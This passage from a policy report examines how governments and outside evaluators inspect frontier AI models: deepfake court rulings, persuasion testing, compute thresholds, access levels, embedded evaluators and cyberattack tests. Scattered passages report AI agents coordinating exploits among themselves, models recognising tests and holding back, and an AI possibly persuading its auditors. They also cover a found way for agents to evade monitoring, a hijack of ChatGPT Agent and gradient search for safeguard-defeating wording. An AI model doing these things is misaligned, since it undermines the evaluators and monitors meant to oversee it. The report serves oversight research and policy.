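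Mendez listed methods that would restrict less speech. California could enforce its existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, pay for public education, or rely on fact-checking, including the notes that users add to each other's posts. It could limit AB 2839 to lies about the time, date, place or manner of voting. It could also allow only candidates who had been harmed to sue, whereas AB 2839 allowed any recipient of the content to do so.

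The same judge struck down a second California law, AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). This ruling is weaker evidence of how free speech protections limit such laws, because he based it on other federal rules, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

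A federal court also found Hawaii's election deepfake law unconstitutional, partly because it applied to speech that merely had a "risk of harming" a candidate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that a judge barred Montana from enforcing its deepfake law against a political group that had sent mailers showing candidates with pride flags, and against the group's leader. Montana can still enforce the law against others for now.

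Cox (2026), in *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons*, reports that an appeals court put free speech ahead of Minnesota's attempt to restrict election disinformation. The case did not concern AI, but it suggests that even a narrow law against disinformation about who can vote might not survive in court.

All these cases concern rules for people who publish or host content, so they do not settle whether a government may examine a model for misinformation. An examination that ended in a published score would restrict much less speech than a ban. A penalty would be harder to defend, because an agency that delayed a model for giving too many "false" answers about immigration would be choosing between political statements. A court would probably scrutinise that as strictly as Mendez scrutinised AB 2839.

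The US federal government has stopped asking for AI models to be examined for misinformation. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, to delete references to misinformation from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that officials could punish speech even without a rule on misinformation. It points out that the executive can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without publishing its reasons or meeting a fixed threshold. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". In Cato's view, this or any future administration could use such powers against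 a company it considered "too woke" or a source of misinformation. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, also intends to act against AI companies if it finds that ideological bias in their products deceives customers.

This warning is persuasive against vague powers, whatever harm they are meant to address. An inspector who may stop a model for being "unsafe" can find a safety reason to stop one that criticises the president. But the warning is weaker against a law that names the harm, requires the test to be published and allows an appeal. Cato itself wants clearer limits on what the government can do.

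### Britain's narrower institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute later funded the persuasion experiments. These decisions are compatible because a government can worry about a hostile state using AI to influence its voters without wanting to rule on whether each message is true.

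The institute treats the results as sensitive. Its policy prevents the researchers from sharing most of the conversations, partly because transcripts showing which arguments worked could help someone train a more persuasive model.

### Whether inspectors should look for it

Of the four tests for including a harm, severity gives the best reason to include persuasion. A close election can decide who governs a country for years, and courts rarely order a new vote. Persuasion is also easier to measure than it seemed a few years ago. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect differences of a few points between persuaders, which is about as clear a result as testers get for many dangerous capabilities. Participants could not pick out the false claims, so the researchers argue that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy it.

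With misinformation, it is hard to decide what counts as a bad result. Very few people have a legitimate need to make nerve gas, so a model that helps people make it is clearly dangerous. But the persuasive skill that helps a foreign government mislead voters also helps a charity raise money, a doctor talk a patient out of smoking, and a small campaign compete with a rich one. An inspector could find that one model moves opinions by 14 points and another by 9, and still not know whether either should be on sale.

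The link between frontier models and damage to elections is also weak. Shortly before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, voters received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote. Nobody needs a frontier model to copy a voice, so inspecting the largest developers would not have prevented the calls. Phone companies were better placed to stop them than any AI developer. Researchers would have to compare turnout among people who received a call with turnout among similar people who did not to find out how many stayed home because of the calls.

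Existing law covers part of the problem, as Mendez observed, but it works slowly. Winning a defamation case a year after the election doesn't put the losing candidate in office. Existing law also does little about a foreign government, or about thousands of private conversations in which no single message is unlawful.

On balance, the evidence supports measuring persuasion but not letting inspectors decide what is true. Persuasion also matters outside elections. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI system with goals of its own might try to persuade its auditors. Persuasive skill therefore bears on loss of control, which the state laws and the EU code already cover, and inspectors could test this skill under that heading without assessing any political opinion.

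The facts of voting would be the least contentious place to start checking for false statements. Election offices publish who may vote, when and where, so an inspector could ask a model those questions in every language it supports and compare its answers with the official ones. Publishing the error rate without a penalty would give the developer a reason to fix mistakes before polling day and leave officials very little opportunity to punish a point of view.

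## Which developers and models come under inspection

Besides naming the harms inspectors should look for, a law has to specify whose models they examine. Lawmakers have mainly based this choice on the computation used to develop a model, the company's revenue, the model's performance in a test, or an official's decision. Computation and revenue are fairly easy to check, but neither measures danger. Tests come closer, but someone first has to decide which models to test, and developers would like to know whether theirs will be tested before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

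### The current thresholds

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all start with training compute when deciding which models to cover. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is treated as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show that it is an exception. The three states set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and include compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for better attempts at tasks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' definitions "materially identical".

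The states also sort developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with that of any companies under the same control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An inspector would mostly check duties that fall on these companies, such as following a published safety framework. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

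| Regime | Models covered | Company size | How the government finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Any | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | No registration |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Large developers file a statement and renew it every two years |
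| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Large developers file a statement and renew it every year |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capability; reportedly closed models only | No published line | The developer volunteers |

In the EU, the two-week notice period starts when a model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that the model will pass it, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*. Developers usually plan the size of a training run in advance, so the notice may be due before the model exists. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because very many businesses use it. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission must keep a public list of the models it treats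 as posing systemic risk.

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The text from the New York State Senate requires the company to give its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. It doesn't have to describe its models unless the state's new oversight office asks for more. Illinois will publish a list of the companies that have filed and can fine others $1,000 a day for not filing, according to the pre-signature text from the Illinois General Assembly. California relies on companies to recognise that its law covers them.

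The NSA's director chooses the models under Executive Order 14409. In August 2026 officials briefed companies on a voluntary framework for applying the order, but the White House has not published the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that it reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "a risk to national security".

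### A worked example

Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, often short words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

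Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This amount of compute is more than three times the EU threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission if it plans to put the model on the European market. None of the three state laws applies, because the compute is about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

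The formula must count only the parameters a model uses on each token, which for some models is a fraction of the total. If this model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. An inspector who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate the compute tenfold.

### Where compute thresholds fail

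Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could use the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the example to match a model that needed 10^26 a year earlier. After a little over two years, 10^25 would be enough. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for hacking or biology skills may fall at a different rate.

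The leading developers also keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold will probably still cover them. It will miss models from companies a year or two behind, and by then those models may have the capabilities that originally worried legislators. Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, because more companies can afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are no longer near the frontier.

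Distillation can bring a capable model below the threshold much faster. A developer has a large model write answers, then trains a small model to imitate them. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens, that takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on them takes another 9 × 10^23. Even if a regulator counts both, the total is less than half the EU threshold, though the small model may have learned much of the large model's skill.

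The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), comments for the state's policy advisers, lists distillation and efficiency gains among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete. New York's original act had a clause on distilled models, but the amended act has none. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes the original version as covering smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build.

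Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to calculate. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 25 trillion tokens of attempted answers and then trains on all of them. The training takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the model's total to 9.6 × 10^25, just below the American line. Writing the answers takes another 2 × 10^25, which would put the total above the line. The state laws count computing for reinforcement learning, which seems to include both steps, but a developer this close to the line has a reason to argue that writing the answers doesn't count.

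The thresholds don't count the computation used to run a model. Users can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies together. Nolan reports how OpenAI's researchers explained their agents' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In tests of an unreleased model, agents that had struggled with their security tasks began leaving notes for one another. They eventually shared partial exploits and handed tasks to each other. A count of training compute would not have detected this cooperation.

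Other people can also change a model after its release. Suppose a small firm downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. The original training run counts towards the model's total computation, so the firm now has a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the frontier threshold themselves, so the firm probably has no duties.

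California's vetoed 2024 bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models of 3 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The European Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as its new provider if the changes took more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm that only removes a model's safeguards would fall below both thresholds, because this takes so little computation.

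Despite these failures, compute has practical advantages. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. Under the law's text on AGORA, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute does well on the first criterion but less well on the second, because outsiders rarely know how long a company trained its model. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). Any change to the definition therefore needs another vote.

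### Models used only inside the company

The state laws apply once a developer starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. Large developers must normally send the state a summary of internal risk every three months. A developer can choose a different schedule in California, but in New York the oversight office has to agree to it. Developers write these summaries themselves, so an official who wants to know what was left out needs another source of information.

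The EU AI Act is less clear about which models it covers. It applies to developers that place a model on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the rules cover the life cycle of models, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report from the Arabic-language news site Arab48. Her reading is easiest to apply when a company plans to sell the model. A company that builds a model only to do its own AI research could argue that the Act never applies.

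The White House framework has a similar weakness because developers submit models shortly before release. Nolan notes that staff would reportedly have limited access to a model during the government's review. But by then the company could already have used the model internally for months.

### Open-weight models and foreign developers

Developers who publish a model's weights are still subject to the state laws, which count letting others copy or modify a model as deployment. The EU exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, but Arab48 notes that models with systemic risk don't qualify.

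The White House framework appears to leave out open-weight models. As Nolan points out, this would exclude the models that worry Washington most, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the case for reviewing it beforehand is stronger than for a closed model. But a Chinese company was unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA, so including open weights would mainly have affected American developers. Those developers may find it easier to catch up without a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

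The EU AI Act applies to developers outside the EU if they place a model on its market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows. In August 2026 the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, and Arab48 reports that Chinese companies received some of them. Arab48 says the office required more than 30 companies to answer questions about safety and security. But according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests to those 30 or so companies concerned copyright and training data, and a separate set concerned safety. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell which developers had to answer which questions.

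New York's act covers models that operate even partly in the state. If a hospital in Buffalo runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, the act could apply to the model's developer, even if it has no office or staff in New York. The state would first have to show that the model's training took more than 10^26 FLOP. Anyone can count the parameters in a model's published weights, but the weights don't reveal how many tokens the developer trained it on.

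### Small firms

California's legislators amended the bill to raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

Revenue is a poor measure of an AI developer's resources because investors fund years of losses. A new company could raise $5 billion, train a model above 10^26 FLOP and sell nothing, and the states would treat it as a smaller developer. The civil penalties in the New York and Illinois texts apply to large developers, so the states may have few means of enforcing even the lighter duties against it. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation. Both the bill and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their research spending would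 cover the new company before it had any customers.

A fixed threshold also affects how companies near it behave. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where a little growth brings a large increase in duties. A company couldn't avoid the revenue threshold by splitting in two, because affiliates' revenue is counted together. But the states look at revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in February wouldn't take on the heavier duties until the following January. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that this might require another law.

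### Published and secret thresholds

Developers can plan around the published compute thresholds, but officials share the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House has also kept the framework itself private, although the order did not classify it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

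Smaller developers object that they cannot read the rules, while their largest competitors had a say in them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. The White House says it is talking to many more companies than those three. Even so, a large developer can learn roughly where the threshold lies by submitting one model after another, which a start-up with a single model can't do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

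Security is a good reason to keep the test questions and scores secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and so avoid review. A published pass mark might suggest to hostile hackers which attacks American agencies find hard to stop. Neither risk explains why a developer can't find out whether the framework covers open-weight models or what "state-of-the-art" means.

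Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the order in June, complained in August that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so people can see and question its decisions.

The government could publish a compute threshold for deciding which models to test and keep only the test classified. Developers would then know in advance whether their model would be tested, and the NSA would not have to reveal its questions. Officials would still need a power like the European Commission's to designate models below the threshold, because a distilled model could otherwise fall under it and escape the test.

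## What inspectors may see, and for how long

Whether a law covers a model or its developer volunteers it for review, inspectors' access can range from a customer's login to a company laptop and a desk near the engineers. An inspector who can only ask a model questions will miss problems that show up in the training records or that only the staff know about. In the United States, inspectors mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, while the European Commission has a legal right to access.

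### From a login to a desk

An inspector with what researchers call black-box access logs in to the public product, types requests and reads the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Newer models can often distinguish tests from real use, so the paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice now looks too strong.

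Testing a product from the outside can still reveal serious flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had seen the product before release, which helped it understand the design. It found two flaws and combined them with a way to hijack the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

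A refusal is harder to interpret. If a model won't write an attack program, it may lack the skill, it may have been trained to decline, or a filter may have blocked the answer. Much of the current case for deeper access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024).

An inspector who gets a version without safety filters can find out what the model itself can do. OpenAI gave UK AISI versions with some protections lifted so that it could test for biological misuse. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to TMCnet.

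Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of it. An inspector who can read the full text may learn whether a model failed a hacking test because it couldn't find the flaw or because it suspected it was being tested and held back. However, a model can also reach an answer for reasons it doesn't write down.

Fine-tuning lets inspectors look for skills that ordinary requests don't bring out. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking exercises, and after brief training on a few solved examples it solves 60% of a new set. The training was so brief that most of the skill was probably already there. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes this test as especially valuable for open-weight models and others that customers can fine-tune, because customers could bring out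 the same skill.

The deepest level of access in the same paper, white-box access, lets evaluators see the model's internal signals, such as activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Gradients show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the result. An inspector's software can use gradients to search systematically for wording that defeats a safeguard, while an outsider would have to guess. Activations might show that a model has recognised a test even if its reasoning text never mentions one, although researchers are still learning how to read them.

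Company documents let inspectors check the developer's argument as well as its model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating AI research. Its reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that it relied on a survey of model use with weaknesses in its sample size and questions, which METR could not have found by testing the model.

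Interviews help inspectors discover which documents they should have asked for. An engineer may know that a colleague objected to a release, or that the team dropped a test because it kept failing. METR interviewed key employees for its review of an earlier Anthropic report, from 2025.

An inspector with a desk inside the company can follow up an unexpected lead the same day and check again after the developer changes something. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, tried a version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws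 that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

Developers don't always grant these kinds of access in this order, and an evaluator who works at a developer's office may never see the weights. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, received reasoning text, training data or model internals. This began to change within weeks, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

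### Thirty days under Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, the US government can get early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. For example, a developer might plan to give such a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027. While the model is still in development, the developer can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials then assess the model with classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether it qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

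If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access from 30 January. The text in the Federal Register allows up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "other trusted partners", in this case the banks and power companies. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and early access should help them strengthen their defences.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Just Security reports that Trump pulled that draft hours before a planned signing in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. A month is enough for many tests of hacking skill, but a broad audit of a company takes longer.

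The review may also come too late for risks from internal use. METR argued in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before public deployment. A developer can ask for a decision on a model still in development, but the order does not require it to ask early, or at all.

The order also doesn't specify what "access" means, which could be a login, a version without filters, or the weights. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests. The details are presumably in the framework that officials finished in August, which the White House has kept private. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say when companies would start using it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for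 the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models.

Several critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the Fable case as evidence of an involuntary approval system, along with a report that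 OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

A company that has watched a competitor lose its market would probably hesitate to refuse a review, as the critics say. Officials can use this pressure to get a model for testing, but it is a poor substitute for a right of access, because no published rule sets out which documents they may demand or when the developer has shown them enough.

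### Information requests and evaluations in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its right of access under the EU AI Act. It usually starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91 it can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its staff may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, where both sides can settle what the documents should cover. The formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline. A developer that supplies false or incomplete information risks a fine.

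Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the information it received was insufficient to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and may demand access to the model through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

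This wording is broad enough to cover most of the technical access described above. It doesn't mention a desk in the company's office, and Article 92 concerns evaluations of a model, so the Commission would have difficulty using it to place a permanent inspector. The Act has no equivalent of the 30-day limit. The Commission sets a deadline in each request for access, and an evaluation could take as long as the investigation needs.

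The Commission made its first formal requests for information in August 2026. These requests let it read company documents and compare one answer with another, or with what the developer has published. It would need an Article 92 evaluation to check the answers against the model.

American officials may see a model before customers do, but only if the developer offers it. The Commission can compel a developer to cooperate, though its powers apply most clearly to models already on the market or being prepared for it.

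### What embedded evaluators have received

In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for a law under which qualified third parties would test models and a government agency could block unsafe ones. He compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company could adopt his September proposal for embedded evaluators on its own, without a law.

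The evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access".

Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

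On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

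OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to inspection.

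The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's access at Anthropic and with the summer pilot.

| Arrangement | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two researchers, three weeks | Escorts on site; devices stay on the premises | A broad summary only; the evaluators may not disclose what OpenAI removed |
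| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Redactions; Apollo must confirm what staff tell it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI |
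| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. In the same piece, Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators until the company fired him, calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". He may have a grievance, but the published terms support his point.

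OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but it is less useful to an employee who wants to raise a problem quietly, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone outside the list.

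Another gap is that, as thezvi observes, none of the agreements has the assessors check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could therefore find that a model behaves well without learning whether managers skipped a required test.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They walk through the plant, watch operators in the control room, attend meetings and read maintenance records. Federal rules require the plant to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation controls. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

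METR's access at Anthropic resembles a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector's access to a nuclear plant in many ways, but it comes from an agreement with the company. A plant's managers have to let an NRC inspector in even if the inspector's questions annoy them. The NRC also keeps inspectors at a plant for years, then rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Apollo's four months at OpenAI, by contrast, may end before the company trains its next large model.

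Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. US law allows examiners of national banks to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their reports are confidential, and even the bank generally may not publish the report about it. METR has much weaker powers to demand information, but more freedom to tell the public what it finds. It needs that freedom more than a bank examiner does, because it cannot order the company to change anything.

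Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, and he expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

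The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach supports his concern. Three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material led them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. More access would not have solved this problem without more people or more days. Six people could still do useful work at Anthropic if they concentrated on a few claims, but their silence on other subjects would not mean approval.

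### Protecting secrets and weights

Developers worry, with some reason, that evaluators will take trade secrets to a rival and that thieves will reach the weights through an evaluator's computers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that someone who can see activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of a model, and potentially its weights, without copying the model file. In August 2026, the evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The Congressional Research Service cautions that collecting model details in federal systems could also attract attackers.

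Secure rooms reduce the risk of theft, because inspectors work at the developer's site, on its machines, and take out only what the developer has cleared. They can still run white-box tests, because their software can run beside the weights without copying them. But they first have to get that software approved and installed, which uses up days of a short visit. They also can't easily consult a colleague elsewhere about a strange result, and an engineer may be reluctant to criticise a manager in front of a company escort.

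Vetting lowers the chance that an inspector is a spy or is careless with secrets. A thorough background check can take months, far longer than the 30 days under Executive Order 14409, so an agency would need a vetted team before any model arrived. The companies and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. This would protect each company's secrets, but few people have the necessary skills. Those who have seen inside two companies are also best placed to notice if one is less careful than the other.

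Confidentiality rules mainly limit what the public learns. The EU AI Act requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets and source code, which should make it easier for developers to hand them over. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary. Some secrecy was reasonable because the full report described ways to evade OpenAI's monitoring. But the information a company most wants to protect may also be the evidence for a finding. METR addressed this in its report on four developers by stating that, except where noted, nothing it had left out at the companies' request was important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether anything important is missing, without learning the secrets themselves.

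Only some kinds of access need the strictest protections. A secure room makes sense for tests that use the weights or internal signals. Reading a risk report or interviewing the person who approved a release doesn't expose the weights, so a confidentiality agreement and a secure laptop may be enough. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's February report largely from documents and written answers.

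## How inspectors test for dangerous capabilities and behaviour

Inspectors can identify a weak safety argument from documents and interviews, but they have to run a model to find out what it can do. In a capability test, they tell the model to do something harmful in a safe setting and measure how far it gets. In a behaviour test, they give it an ordinary task and watch for harmful actions that nobody asked for.

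The persuasion experiments were capability tests, which examiners also use to assess the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. For loss of control, they need behaviour tests, which are harder to design because the examiner doesn't know in advance what the model might do.

### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An AI agent (a model running in software that lets it act over many steps) starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, from identifying its machines to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

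The institute counts how many steps the agent completes and how often it finishes the attack. The step count lets researchers compare models that never finish. A finished attack is more worrying, because an intruder who gets stuck halfway may gain nothing.

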